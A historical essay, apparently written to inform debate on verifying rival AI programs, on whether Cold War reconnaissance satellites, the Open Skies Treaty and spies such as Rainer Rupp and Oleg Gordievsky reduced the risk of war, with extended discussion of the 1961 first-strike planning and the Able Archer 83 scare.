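The two governments wrote this habit into law in May 1972, when they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and an interim agreement that froze their numbers of missile launchers. Each side would check the other's compliance by "national technical means", the treaty term for a state's own monitoring systems, chiefly satellites. Each promised not to interfere with the other's systems or deliberately conceal things from them. American negotiators had to write these rules about satellites that their government would not officially acknowledge until 1978. The interim agreement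 also suited satellite monitoring, because it limited launchers, which could be counted from orbit, and left out the number of warheads inside each missile.

The two sides never fully tolerated each other's satellites. The Soviet Union had tested a weapon for destroying satellites, paused the tests around the time of the negotiations, and later resumed them. In January 1977, President Ford ordered the development of an American one.

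Later arms treaties repeated the promise of non-interference, including New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear forces. New START and its pledge expired in February 2026 with no successor in place. The two countries still have the mutual vulnerability that led them to tolerate satellites before 1972, but they had valued a written promise enough to renew it for half a century.

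### The case that satellites kept the peace

The Cold War historian John Lewis Gaddis made the best-known argument for a "reconnaissance revolution" in *The Long Peace* (1987). He counted mutual satellite surveillance among the reasons the superpowers never fought each other. Neither could easily prepare a large surprise attack unobserved, and both could sign arms agreements without trusting the other's word.

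Muszyński-Sulima, who had access to documents that were still secret when Gaddis wrote, goes further. On this account, CORONA showed American leaders that they were far ahead and could survive an attack with enough weapons left to retaliate, so they no longer had a reason to consider a preventive strike. By 1964 the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union had at most 220 heavy bombers and 197 missiles able to reach the United States, which had more than 1,100 long-range bombers and 800 ICBMs.

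Perhaps the best example comes from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Clouds hid Cuba from the satellite assigned to photograph it. But CORONA pictures of Eastern Europe showed that the Soviet Union's allies had raised their forces' readiness only slightly, and Kennedy's advisers concluded that Moscow was not preparing for a major war. The fear in this case was of an imminent attack, which information can settle better than it can settle other fears.

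The cameras could not reliably warn of an attack. An early Soviet ICBM took as much as a day to roll out and fuel, which gave a satellite some chance of catching it. Newer missiles took far less time, and CORONA's film had to return to Earth before anyone could look at it. The United States therefore built a second system, Midas, to detect the heat of a launch. Its sensors often registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missiles, producing the kind of false alarm that worried Schelling. A better system replaced it from 1970.

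#### A statistical test

One case can't show that satellites cause peace, but *Spying from Space* (Early and Gartzke, 2021) tested for the effect across many countries. The study examined pairs of states from 1950 to 2010, each consisting of a potential aggressor and a potential target. Militarized disputes with high casualties were significantly less likely when either state had reconnaissance satellites, and the effect was especially strong when both did.

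Gartzke and Early explain their reasoning more fully in an article for the Lowy Institute. An attacker that knows it is being watched can't count on surprise, so it is more likely to look for another option, and a state that can watch its rivals has less need to attack preemptively. They also address the objection that satellites would help an aggressor too. They argue that everyone knows about the advantage and no one can easily remove it, so the weaker side will usually make concessions before any fighting starts. If that is right, some of the peace in their data comes from satellite owners getting what they want without a war, which might not reassure weaker states.

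The result held up when Gartzke and Early accounted for national power, distance, alliances, existing rivalries and other factors. But the first countries to have satellites, the United States, the Soviet Union and China, already had nuclear weapons. For much of the period, when both states in a pair had satellites, each could also destroy the other's cities. That gave them strong reasons to avoid a bloody war whether or not they could photograph each other. Controlling for national power only partly separates the effect of satellites from that of nuclear weapons.

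No state had a working spy satellite in the 1950s, so any other change that made major wars rarer after 1960 could also look like an effect of satellites. An ideal test would compare otherwise similar pairs of states just before and after one of them launched its first satellite, but there are too few such launches, and too few serious wars, for that comparison to be very informative. The study is decent evidence that satellites are correlated with peace, but weaker evidence that they cause it.

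In a later article for 360info, Gartzke and Early argue that satellites denied Russia strategic surprise when it massed its army around Ukraine from late 2021. American and British officials publicly predicted the attack, sometimes down to the place and time, but Russia invaded anyway. Gartzke and Early compare satellite surveillance to a security camera, which deters many burglars and films the rest. The comparison is fair, but it also shows that surveillance deters only attackers who need to go unseen.

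### A list of targets

In September 1961, the same month that the estimate of Soviet launchers fell to between 10 and 25, a White House adviser proposed a plan for a nuclear first strike. Such a strike was thinkable partly because the Soviet Union had so few missiles. This is hard to reconcile with Muszyński-Sulima's claim that the new intelligence ended serious talk of a preventive strike.

By 1961, Khrushchev had threatened Western access to Berlin. If the crisis escalated, the American war plan for that year was to hit nearly everything in the Soviet Union, Eastern Europe and China. Carl Kaysen, an economist on the National Security Council staff, noted in *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961) that the full attack was expected to kill 54 percent of the Soviet population. He thought no president would order this over a blocked road to Berlin, and suggested preparing a smaller surprise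 attack on the weapons that could reach the United States.

Kaysen counted 46 bomber bases, 26 forward bases that the bombers would have to pass through, and at most 8 ICBM sites with two aim points each, for a total of 88 aim points. The first wave could skip the forward bases, which left 62. A third of the bombers could each hit two targets that lay close together, so 41 planes would be enough, or 55 with an allowance for losses on the way. Flying low and spread out, they might arrive without warning. He put the likely Soviet deaths at between 500,000 and a million.

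The year before, analysts had expected a Soviet force of 140 to 200 missiles. Attacking that many might have required many more planes, and Kaysen feared that the Soviet Union would detect a large raid in time to launch. In a 1986 interview for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, he confirmed that one reason for thinking the plan might work was that "we had really identified a very small number" of operational ICBM sites. He added that he wasn't very confident, and that he had wanted to see what such a plan would look like, not to carry it out. Some colleagues objected at the time that making a plan is the first step toward using it. Kaysen replied that having only a plan for an enormous attack might make an enormous attack more likely.

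The intelligence was also less complete than the plan needed. Kaysen could give locations for only four of the eight possible ICBM sites. He allowed 25 aim points for what were evidently the missiles facing Western Europe. Later that month, American analysts reported that they had firmly identified about 50 sites for such missiles in the western Soviet Union and believed there were about 75. A strike based on Kaysen's numbers would have left most of those missiles to a second wave that had no locations for them.

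Kennedy took the idea seriously enough to ask the military about it. *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration* (Burr, 2001) describes a list of questions sent on September 19, including whether a limited first strike was feasible and how dangerous a false alarm would be. The next day Kennedy met General Thomas Power, who commanded the bomber force. Power doubted that the Soviet Union had only about 20 ICBM launch pads and wanted to send the U-2 back to look for more. He advised that if general nuclear war was inevitable, the United States should strike first once it had located the key Soviet weapons. For Power, better reconnaissance was a step toward an attack. Kennedy made no comment but asked how quickly the Soviets could launch. In October the chairman of the Joint Chiefs defended the existing war plan and let Kaysen's proposal drop.

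The satellites were only partly responsible for the episode. Their pictures changed estimates of the losses the United States would suffer if it attacked, but the military had been preparing plans for preemptive nuclear attack since 1957. The American Prospect (1994) published the record of a briefing in July 1961, before the big revision, at which military and intelligence leaders described to Kennedy how a surprise attack on the Soviet Union would unfold. Some of them apparently expected a window of American missile superiority in late 1963.

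Reconnaissance makes war less likely only when the reassurance it provides outweighs the added incentive to strike. The examples in the previous section fixed the loss from a strike at 30, against 100 for a hostile breakthrough. If good photographs of the targets cut the loss from a strike to 15, the threshold for striking falls from 30 to 15 percent. A government that puts the danger at 20 percent would have waited without the photographs, but now it attacks, even though its estimate has not changed. It would still wait only if the photographs also lowered that estimate below 15 percent.

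Later satellites served both purposes more efficiently. The Space Policy Institute's *SPI Professor Aaron Bateman Published in The International History Review* (2024) describes Bateman's research in newly declassified files on how reconnaissance technology helped make American nuclear and conventional targeting more flexible late in the Cold War. Satellites have also aided defense in the war in Ukraine. The United States has supplied Ukraine with satellite imagery and other intelligence, and Ukrainian troops needed to know where Russian tanks were before they could ambush them.

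### What exposure did to the weaker side

On October 21, 1961, in a speech that Kennedy had approved, Deputy Defense Secretary Roswell Gilpatric told an audience of business leaders that the United States did not have to take Soviet boasts about missiles at face value. He gave no count of Soviet ICBMs, but he described American forces in some detail and said that any attack that brought them into play would be "an act of self-destruction". Khrushchev had withdrawn his deadline on Berlin four days earlier, and according to Burr, Kennedy wanted to impress on him the importance of negotiating.

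Reassured by the satellites, American officials were now using what they had learned to put pressure on Moscow. Naftali, drawing on Soviet records, says that in late 1959 Khrushchev decided to put money into future missiles and consumer goods while cutting conventional forces, and bluffed to hide the resulting weakness. He feared that the Americans would exploit it if they found out. Moscow also had a spy, an American colonel working for the Joint Chiefs, with access to the national intelligence estimates. This inside information gave Khrushchev some idea of what his opponents believed as he bluffed, and so helped to sustain a dangerous misunderstanding.

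Some historians link Gilpatric's speech to Khrushchev's decision the following spring to send missiles to Cuba. Khrushchev had very few missiles that could reach the United States from Soviet territory, but hundreds of shorter-range ones that could reach it from Cuba. With his bluff exposed, moving some of those to Cuba was the quickest way to get the strength he had pretended to have.

The speech was at most one cause among several. Khrushchev also wanted to protect Cuba's government from another American-backed invasion, and he resented the American Jupiter missiles across the border in Turkey. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* treats stationing such missiles in Europe as a crucial step toward the crisis and lists the myth of the missile gap as a second factor. Khrushchev learned from the speech that the Americans knew how few missiles he had and were willing to say so. He might have concluded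 the same from America's firm policy on Berlin, even if Gilpatric had stayed silent.

Still, the side being observed can end up with more to fear, as the Soviet Union did in 1961. People who argue for letting a rival look tend to consider only the rival's fear. If the rival finds strength, both sides may be calmer, because an attack would plainly fail. But finding weakness reduces the rival's fear and increases the observed side's, perhaps enough to make the observed side take risks.

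### A fear that outlasted good pictures

Accurate reconnaissance didn't always persuade people who expected the worst. The Air Force's intelligence chief dissented from the September 1961 estimate, insisting that the Soviets had about 50 launchers. The Air Force wanted a much larger American missile force, and Kaysen recalled requests for as many as 10,000 missiles. Kaysen and the president's science adviser argued that, with the Soviet force so small, the United States needed perhaps half of the 1,000 Minuteman missiles that the defense secretary proposed. Kennedy approved all 1,000. The Air Force's demands and his own campaign speeches about the missile gap made a smaller number politically difficult.

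In 1976, George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, let panels of outside experts reexamine the evidence behind the official estimates. The best known of these panels was Team B, led by the historian Richard Pipes. Its members had a decade and a half of satellite photographs to draw on, and they concluded that the agency had badly underestimated Soviet ambitions. They believed Moscow wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear war. When they found no sign that the Soviet navy could track American submarines without sonar, they suggested that it might have deployed a system for doing so that nobody had detected.

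This reasoning resembles that of analysts in 1960, who refused to treat a lack of evidence for missiles as evidence that there were none. Those analysts had the excuse that they couldn't check. Team B had satellite pictures, but its disagreement with the CIA was mostly about things a camera can't record, such as what Soviet doctrine meant and what Soviet leaders would do with an advantage. Its members also had a legitimate complaint that the agency's forecasts in the 1960s had been too low. Satellite pictures limited what a worried person could believe about the number of Soviet silos, but they did much less to limit beliefs about Soviet intentions.

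### Weighing the record

It is hard to say how much difference reconnaissance satellites made, because the United States did not attack the Soviet Union before it had them either. For more than a decade after the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, the United States had very poor intelligence and a number of its officers favored preventive war, but three presidents declined to start one. Nobody can show that the CORONA satellites stopped an attack that would otherwise have happened.

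The autumn of 1961 is, if anything, a harder test. The new estimate was that the Soviet Union had 10 to 25 launchers and would have perhaps 75 to 125 in two years. Such an estimate could badly alarm a government that fears a shift in power, because it suggests that attacking now would bring far fewer losses than attacking later. Kennedy had the estimate and a rough plan of attack, yet he chose to negotiate during a crisis. Reassurance probably influenced him less than the bombers, submarines and shorter-range missiles that might survive a first strike, since even a few of them could have destroyed American or European cities.

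The evidence is better for two smaller benefits. Satellites helped American leaders judge during a crisis whether Soviet forces were preparing to attack, and made it possible to limit missile launchers by treaty even though neither side would accept much inspection on its own soil. Both benefits came from overt observation, which the two governments eventually agreed to protect. On balance, the satellites very likely made the Cold War safer, mainly by reducing the danger of preemptive war and, less clearly, of preventive war.

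Satellite surveillance also became less dangerous to the country being watched over time. In 1961 the Soviet launch sites were few, fixed and unprotected, so photographs of them gave the United States most of what it needed to plan an attack. Both countries later moved missiles into hardened silos and put more of them on submarines, which satellites could not track underwater. Each could then let the other count much of its force without exposing all of it to attack. An AI program that depends on a few large data centers is more like the Soviet missile force of 1961 than the forces that came later.

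## What does the history of Open Skies show about letting a rival look?

At a summit in Geneva on July 21, 1955, before the United States could photograph the Soviet Union from orbit, President Eisenhower asked for permission to do so from the air. In his *Statement on Disarmament Presented at the Geneva Conference* (1955), he proposed that each country give the other "a complete blueprint of our military establishments" and let the other's planes photograph its territory. Each could take unlimited pictures and bring them home to study. Eisenhower argued that this would guard both against a great surprise attack. He called it only a beginning, since nobody yet knew how to verify that a country had given up its nuclear weapons.

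### Why the Soviet Union refused

Soviet officials complained in public that the plan didn't go far enough, but they actually rejected it as a "Western espionage plot", according to the political scientist Dan Lindley's *Promoting Peace with Information* (2006). The Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, had his own plan for inspectors on the ground, and he turned down aerial inspection again in February 1956.

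The charge of spying was partly fair. Eisenhower wanted to calm both sides, but General Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, expected the United States to gain more intelligence than it gave away. Both countries would have had the same right to look, but the Americans had far more to discover because Soviet agents could already learn a great deal about an open society like the United States.

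Secrecy also protected the Soviet Union because it was the weaker side. Lindley argues that weak states tend to depend more on bluffing, so they lose more when others can check. He also cites the political scientist Barry Posen's warning that inspections can show an attacker where a country's defenses are and where they are thin. Moscow faced both dangers in 1961, when American officials used satellite pictures to outline a first strike and then to call Khrushchev's bluff.

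But Soviet secrecy fed American fear of a missile gap, which helped to enlarge the American force. Soviet leaders in effect accepted a larger American arsenal in exchange for making it harder to aim. That may have been a bad trade, but a weak state could reasonably have made it.

### The treaty of 1992

President George H. W. Bush revived the idea in May 1989, partly to test whether the Soviet Union's new openness was genuine. Canada persuaded him to include both sides' allies, and talks opened in February 1990. Soviet negotiators still worried about spying. They proposed a common fleet of planes, a shared center for processing the data, and sensors just good enough to spot large troop movements. NATO countries wanted sharper sensors because they kept few forces ready and needed early warning to call up reserves. The Soviet Union refused to open all of its territory to flights until late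 1991, when it was collapsing. The parties signed the Treaty on Open Skies in Helsinki on March 24, 1992.

Russia then put off ratifying the treaty for nearly a decade. Lindley attributes the delay to a suspicious parliament, the troubles in Chechnya, and reluctance, even after the Cold War, to let foreigners see how badly the country had decayed. By the time Russia ratified the treaty, its satellites had declined too, which made the flights more useful to it. The treaty took effect on January 1, 2002.

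Each party had to accept a yearly quota of flights and could make the same number itself. Davis, in *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies*, gives the quota as 42 for the United States, 42 for Russia and Belarus together, and 12 or fewer for every other party. Countries could not close any area to observers, and they could restrict or change a flight only because of weather or safety. The observers gave 72 hours' notice. Their planes could carry cameras, infrared scanners and radar, but no equipment for intercepting signals. The pictures could show details as small as 30 centimeters, enough to tell a tank from a truck, and any party could get copies for the cost of reproduction. By 2020 the parties had made more than 1,500 flights.

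A country can hide a secret weapon in three days, but not an army. Francis Stenger, an American official who helped run the program, told Lindley that hiding weapons didn't defeat the purpose of the flights, which was to reveal national intentions, for example by showing troops massing, rather than national secrets.

The flights mattered most to countries without satellites. Davis describes them as an independent way for small and medium-sized European states to collect intelligence. Those states could also buy commercial satellite pictures, but Stenger said in the mid-2000s that nobody trusted the pictures because someone could have altered them. On an Open Skies flight, the observing country's own crew could vouch for the pictures.

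Even so, Lindley found it very hard to document a case in which the flights changed one country's view of the threat from another. His one clear example comes from a separate agreement between Hungary and Romania. In March 1990, almost 20,000 ethnic Hungarians and Romanians fought in the Transylvanian town of Tirgu Mures. Romania proposed mutual flights that July, negotiators later settled the main points in three days, and the two governments signed in May 1991. Each could make four flights a year. Hungary's negotiator, who was not a neutral judge, called the effects enormous. Lindley thinks the appearance of openness helped the two countries as much as what the cameras recorded, but that the symbolism did help persuade both publics to favor peace.

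Flights over Ukraine were partly symbolic too. In December 2018, after Russia seized three Ukrainian naval vessels near Crimea, the United States and several allies made a special flight over Ukraine at its request, largely to show support. But Ukraine also valued the treaty as a source of information about Russian troop movements. It opposed an American withdrawal because it feared that Russia would then cut back or ban flights.

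### How the treaty lost both rivals

Russia restricted flights over some of its most sensitive territory. From 2010 it barred them within 10 kilometers of its border with Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two breakaway regions of Georgia that it recognizes as independent. The treaty forbade flights that close to the border of a non-member, but other parties regarded both regions as part of Georgia, a member. Georgia retaliated in 2012 by banning Russian flights. In 2014 Russia limited the length of flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory between Poland and Lithuania, to 500 kilometers, saying that a Polish flight had endangered civil aviation. In 2019 it refused a Canadian-American flight over a military exercise, again citing safety.

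Other countries restricted flights too. In 2016 Russia complained that Turkey had refused a flight near the Syrian border, and in 2017 the United States limited the length of Russian flights over Hawaii, the home of the US Pacific Fleet. In 2018 the dispute over Georgia kept the parties from agreeing on quotas, and they made no regular flights.

The United States announced in May 2020 that it would leave the Open Skies Treaty because of Russian violations, and it left on November 22. Its case was rather weak. According to Davis, no other party suggested that Russia's conduct was bad enough to endanger the treaty, and in February 2020 Russia had allowed a flight of 505 kilometers over Kaliningrad. But the United States had less to lose than its allies did. *The Open Skies Treaty and Prospects for European Confidence-Building Measures*, published by the London think tank RUSI, describes the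 American observation planes as barely flyable and still using wet film, and says satellites were clearly better.

Russia then demanded binding promises that the remaining parties would not pass their pictures to the United States, as it suspected they would. Sixteen European states rejected the ultimatum on December 30, 2020, according to SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) pointed out that the pictures would add little to what American satellites already provided, and thought Russia cared less about security than about equal status with the United States.

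Russia left the Open Skies Treaty in December 2021, while its army was massing around Ukraine. Supporters of such treaties argue that breaking one warns others of hostile intentions. This exit was a poor warning, because Russia had announced it eleven months earlier and could blame the Americans for leaving first.

As Russia prepared to leave, Rammer (2021) reported concern in *Russia Officially Leaves Open Skies Treaty* that the treaty might lose its rationale, and it largely has. The treaty still has 32 parties and a commission in Vienna, according to the OSCE's *Open Skies Consultative Commission*, but 28 of those parties belong to NATO, and none of them can use it to observe Russia.

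### When openness calmed a dispute and when it didn't

Lindley's main evidence comes from the diplomacy of Europe's great powers after 1814 and from four United Nations peacekeeping missions. Information helped most in Cambodia and Namibia, where people had little reliable news. Before Cambodia's 1993 election, some voters feared pencils in the polling booths contained radio beacons that would reveal their choices. The UN's radio station and other campaigns helped dispel such rumors, and 90 percent of voters turned out. In Cyprus, peacekeepers calmed some rumors during violent protests in 1996, but Greek and Turkish Cypriots were often too suspicious of each other to believe reassuring reports about construction along the buffer zone.

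Openness helped keep the peace among the great powers by making threats clearer. On January 3, 1815, Austria, Britain and France signed a secret alliance against Russia and Prussia, which were pressing claims to Poland and Saxony. The British foreign minister told the tsar about the alliance the next day, and Russia soon made Prussia back down. The news helped prevent a war because it was alarming, which fits Fearon's theory of private information better than it fits the argument for spying.

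An elaborate system of inspections on the Golan Heights added almost nothing. After the war of October 1973, Israel and Syria agreed to a buffer zone about 80 kilometers long that neither army could enter. Within 10 kilometers of the zone, each country could keep at most 6,000 soldiers, 75 tanks and 36 short-range artillery pieces on its side, with looser limits farther back. UN observers visited about 500 positions every two weeks.

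Lindley found that the observers couldn't enter buildings and had to take the local commander's word for troop numbers. They came on a fixed schedule, so Israel sometimes moved weapons forward for exercises and pulled them back before the next visit. Neither side seemed to care. When Lindley visited in 1996, the UN commander had not received a request for a special inspection in a year and a half. By some accounts, 99 percent of violations involved shepherds following their sheep across the line.

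The Israeli and Syrian armies, especially Israel's, already knew more about each other than the UN could tell them, and neither wanted a war on the Golan. Syria reduced its forces there in 1982, while it was fighting Israel in Lebanon. The troop limits may have helped a little by making preparations for an attack easier to notice. But the inspections needed Syria's cooperation. They stopped on the Syrian side in July 2012, during the civil war, when Syria's army no longer sent officers to accompany the observers, according to *A Ship Upon a Bygone Sea*, from the Israeli think tank INSS.

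More openness might have prevented the Golan agreement. Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, negotiated it in 1974 by traveling between Israel and Syria. He thought their opening positions were so far apart that revealing Israel's first plan to Syria could end the talks, so he told Syria nothing about it. Lindley believes this secrecy almost certainly prevented deadlock or something worse.

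Lindley concludes that openness calms fears only when people's fears are mistaken and not too firmly held, and when they lack other good sources of information. He found it moderately helpful overall and rarely harmful. But peacekeepers usually arrive after the two sides have agreed to stop fighting, so the missions he studied provide little evidence on whether openness could avert a preventive war. Governments with rival AI programs might have fewer other good sources of information about each other than the armies on the Golan did. If they were as suspicious as the two sides in Cyprus, though, they might still not believe what they saw.

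### What consent adds, and why states withhold it

A government shows that it is willing to be seen when it agrees to observation, but not when a spy succeeds against it. A government that agrees also knows that others are watching. Without that knowledge, the fear of discovery couldn't deter it from arming, as it does in Debs and Monteiro's model. When both sides hold the same pictures, they can argue about what the pictures show, and other countries can check. A government that relies on a spy often can't produce its evidence without exposing the spy, so it will struggle to convince its allies or to ask its rival for an explanation.

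Equal rights also make observation easier to accept, since neither side has to treat it as a defeat, but they don't guarantee equal benefits. When Russia asked in 2016 to put digital sensors on one of its planes, some critics objected that Russia would collect more precise intelligence than other parties could, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Treaty rules required any new sensor to be commercially available to every party, but the Americans were still using film.

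The governments whose fear of attack is most dangerous are the least likely to agree to inspection. A government that expects an attack would gain a great deal from inspecting its rival, but it would have to expose its own bases in return, just when it most wants to hide them. A government planning a surprise attack will also refuse. A rival therefore can't tell from a refusal whether the other government is weak or aggressive, and American analysts in the 1950s mostly guessed wrong.

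Agreed observation may also look more effective than it is, because it requires consent, and states tend to consent when they are already less afraid. The treaty took effect in 2002, the same year the United States and Russia agreed to cut their nuclear warheads without provisions for verification. When relations worsened, the restrictions multiplied and both countries left. The flights may have slowed that decline, but they didn't stop it. Espionage doesn't depend on good relations, so a state can still try it against a rival that has refused to be observed.

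## Can spies reveal what a rival intends, and does that calm their own side?

Satellites and observation flights can show how many weapons a rival has, but not what it plans to do. A spy in the right office can sometimes find that out. In the best-known example of a spy calming his own side, an East German agent at NATO headquarters says he reported in November 1983 that the West was not about to attack.

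Relations between the superpowers were very bad in the autumn of 1983. On September 1, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people aboard. In October, the United States invaded Grenada. NATO was about to station new American missiles in Western Europe, and Soviet leaders feared that these could destroy their command posts with little warning. From November 2 to 11, NATO held Able Archer 83, a yearly exercise in which headquarters staff practiced the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. In the script, Soviet troops invaded West Germany using chemical weapons, and NATO eventually responded with nuclear strikes. Soviet planners thought an exercise was good cover for a real attack, having used one that way before invading Czechoslovakia in 1968.

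### The agent inside NATO

Rainer Rupp began working for the Stasi, East Germany's security and intelligence service, as a student, out of political conviction. He joined NATO in 1977 and photographed about 10,000 pages of classified documents over the next decade. He sent his messages from phone booths, using a calculator-like device that turned coded text into a short burst of static. By his account, his handlers contacted him on November 9, 1983, to ask whether NATO was preparing a nuclear attack. In an interview for The Berliner's *Cooling the Cold War*, he said he told them it wasn't, as far as he could see from his position.

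If this is accurate, it is close to an ideal case for the argument that spying keeps the peace. A frightened government wanted to know whether an attack was imminent, and its source, Rupp, could find out. His answer was true and reassuring, and NATO could not have staged the evidence to fool him because it didn't know he was a spy.

The Berliner goes further, saying the Soviet Union called off an offensive when the message arrived, but there is no good evidence that it had planned one. Rupp said that other people had credited him with preventing a war and that he had never claimed this himself.

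Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence service for more than thirty years, made the broader claim in his memoirs that spies on both sides had helped keep Europe at peace by assuring leaders that nobody was about to surprise them. He had a strong interest in saying so, because his country no longer existed and a German court had tried him for treason.

The surviving files don't support the claim that Rupp's reports calmed Moscow. The Stasi shredded many files in late 1989 but spared those that made its agents look like competent professionals or peacemakers. A report from Rupp that calmed Moscow is the kind of document its officers would have kept. But the historian Vojtech Mastny, a contributor to *Did intelligence matter in the Cold War?* (Herman, McDonald and Mastny, 2006), found that the records East German officers saved to improve their reputations all portrayed NATO's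 intentions as aggressive.

Moscow may not have needed Rupp. *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (Miles, 2021) describes an East German military report whose writers knew the exercise's script beforehand. They explained that the nuclear escalation served the purposes of the exercise and didn't reflect NATO's view of the real situation. A Soviet general also recalled that his colleagues listened to the hourly test signal on NATO's nuclear release circuits and expected to recognize a real order. This interception was also covert access, but it could show only whether NATO had ordered a strike. Officials could be confident that it hadn't and still believe, as the Stasi's files suggest, that NATO was aggressive in the long run.

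### A search for signs of attack

The KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, was meanwhile looking for signs that the West was preparing a nuclear first strike. In 1981, under its chairman Yuri Andropov, who became Soviet leader in November 1982, it started a program called RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". The KGB expected preparations for a strike to disrupt ordinary routines, so officers abroad had to report on alert levels at NATO bases, how late the lights stayed on in defense ministries, and reportedly even whether the Americans had moved the Declaration of Independence somewhere safer.

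Such signs usually have innocent explanations. In late October 1983, Soviet officers noticed tighter security at American bases and more coded messages between Washington and London, and considered both possible preparations for an attack. The tighter security was a response to the bombing of a US Marine barracks in Beirut, and the messages were about Grenada, a former British colony.

A list of warning signs can create alarm even if every report is true. Suppose the chance of an attack is one in 1,000, and officers watch for 20 independent signs. Each sign appears 90 percent of the time before an attack and 10 percent of the time otherwise. At least three will appear in about a third of ordinary weeks. If officers report three signs but not the 17 that are missing, an analyst who considers only those reports will put the chance of an attack at 42 percent. Including the missing signs would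 lower that estimate to almost zero.

KGB officers in London who didn't fear a Western attack may have made their superiors in Moscow more afraid of one. Oleg Gordievsky, an officer there who was secretly working for Britain, never believed that the West was planning to attack. According to documents published by the National Security Archive, he said that his station had ignored Moscow's requests until it was clear that headquarters was serious. In the summer of 1983, the station sent reports that he later thought might have added to the hysteria.

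Historians disagree about how much this mattered. In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, Miles argues that RYaN was still a small research project in 1983, and that only Gordievsky's memory links it to Able Archer. The KGB documents Gordievsky smuggled out confirm that the program existed, but none mentions a connection with the exercise. A month before Able Archer, the head of KGB foreign intelligence told the Stasi that the fundamental decisions about RYaN had yet to be made. Wolf called RYaN a "burdensome waste of time".

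### How frightened was Moscow?

Some Soviet forces did react to the exercise. On the morning of November 5, Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe, read that Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany had gone on alert. The divisions had orders to arm a squadron in every regiment, perhaps 108 aircraft in all, and keep them ready to take off within 30 minutes. His commander asked whether to raise American readiness. Perroots advised him to watch and wait, and the Soviet units later returned to normal.

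In December, Perroots received a report that a second Soviet air force formation had gone on alert, with "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". He wrote in 1989 that he wasn't sure what he would have advised if he had known this at the time. The gaps in American intelligence may have made the crisis safer. If the Americans had known more about what Soviet aircraft were doing, but not why, they might have raised their own alert. According to Gordievsky, KGB analysts expected a real Western attack to begin from the alert level that NATO was simulating.

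Perroots's memo led the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board to review the episode. After reading hundreds of documents and conducting more than 75 interviews, the board concluded in February 1990 that the United States might unintentionally have put its relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". It thought some Soviet forces had been preparing to preempt or answer a NATO strike. It also criticized two American intelligence estimates from 1984, which had confidently dismissed Soviet talk of war as propaganda. The board said the president should have received alternative explanations and an assessment of the risk of choosing the wrong one.

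The 1984 analysts had a decent argument, though, because Moscow would presumably have alerted more than selected air units if it had really expected a nuclear attack. Miles adds testimony from senior Soviet officers, including the chief adviser on nuclear doctrine to the General Staff, who remembered great tension in 1983 but said nobody had believed a strike was imminent. An aide to several Soviet leaders said of the campaign against the American missiles, "we scared our own people".

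Soviet officers worried about NATO exercises, at least in general terms. The National Security Archive (2018) published a confidential Soviet military article from February 1984 that said it had become difficult to tell NATO's exercises from preparations for real aggression. Fraise and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Able Archer* that nobody yet knows how close the Able Archer exercise came to causing a war. They found no compelling evidence that Soviet leaders believed an attack had begun, but important Soviet records are still secret, and a local commander could have made a dangerous mistake regardless of what those leaders believed.

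On current evidence, Soviet leaders were probably not about to strike, so Rupp's message probably didn't stop an attack. It may still have eased someone's anxiety, which would be a benefit, though a much smaller one than preventing a nuclear war.

### The spy who reported fear

Gordievsky's reports suggest another way a spy might help keep the peace. He told the West that its rival was afraid, and a government that learns this can try to be less frightening. Schelling similarly thought a state might want to help its enemy avoid false alarms.

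Michael Herman, a former British intelligence officer who contributed to the same volume as Mastny, says that British analysts used Gordievsky's evidence in early 1984 to establish that Soviet fears had been genuine. He thinks their assessment influenced President Reagan's shift that year from calling the Soviet Union an "evil empire" to speaking more moderately.

Reagan's former national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, disagreed. He said in 1988 that he had discussed the reports with Reagan several times, but that Reagan had always planned to build up American strength in his first term and negotiate in his second. According to McFarlane, Reagan thought the Soviets were either strangely paranoid or pretending to be afraid, and saw no reason to change course in either case.

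The National Security Archive points to Reagan's diary entry of November 18, 1983, which contradicts this. Reagan wrote that the Soviets were so afraid of an attack that the United States should tell them "no one here has any intention" of launching one. He was clearly willing to reassure them, but he wrote this months before the British assessment and didn't mention a spy, so the entry is weak evidence that Gordievsky changed his mind.

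American analysts also had a reasonable objection to relying on Gordievsky, because they suspected that Soviet propaganda about the danger of war had spread through the KGB and was reaching the West through human sources. An honest, well-placed agent can only report what his colleagues say and what his superiors order, and Soviet leaders might have had political reasons to exaggerate the threat when speaking to their own officials. Gordievsky himself wondered whether RYaN was partly an internal political maneuver. He also knew nothing about the alert of Soviet aircraft during Able Archer, which would have been relevant evidence.

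### Calm at home, alarm abroad

Herman argues that Western leaders were confident mainly because they believed their intelligence services would warn them of an attack. Like RYaN, the services watched for departures from normal routine, and they didn't expect to find proof of a Soviet decision to go to war. This confidence may have been somewhat misplaced, since the services failed to warn of the Soviet military moves against Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. But it meant that American presidents never thought they were about to suffer another Pearl Harbor.

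Western intelligence seems to have calmed its own side while Soviet intelligence alarmed its own, even if both used similar methods. A likely reason is that the Western services tracked Soviet forces around the clock and produced enormous quantities of dull reports. Herman calls most of this material useless, strictly speaking, but a steady record of nothing happening is evidence of peace. KGB officers had orders to find signs of war, so they had little reason to send such evidence.

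The methods that reassured Western governments often frightened the Soviet government. Some American planes flew straight toward Sevastopol, a Soviet naval base, and turned away at the last moment to record how the air defenses reacted. The operators of those defenses had to consider that the next plane might be a bomber. Soviet forces shot down more than 20 American aircraft between 1947 and 1960, about a dozen of which were reportedly intercepting signals. After a Soviet pilot destroyed the Korean airliner in 1983, the KGB's foreign intelligence chief told the Stasi that officials in Moscow were certain it had been a spy plane.

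According to Herman, Western analysts seldom knew how much provocative intelligence collection and covert action their own governments were carrying out. So they were judging whether Soviet fear was reasonable without knowing much of what had caused it.

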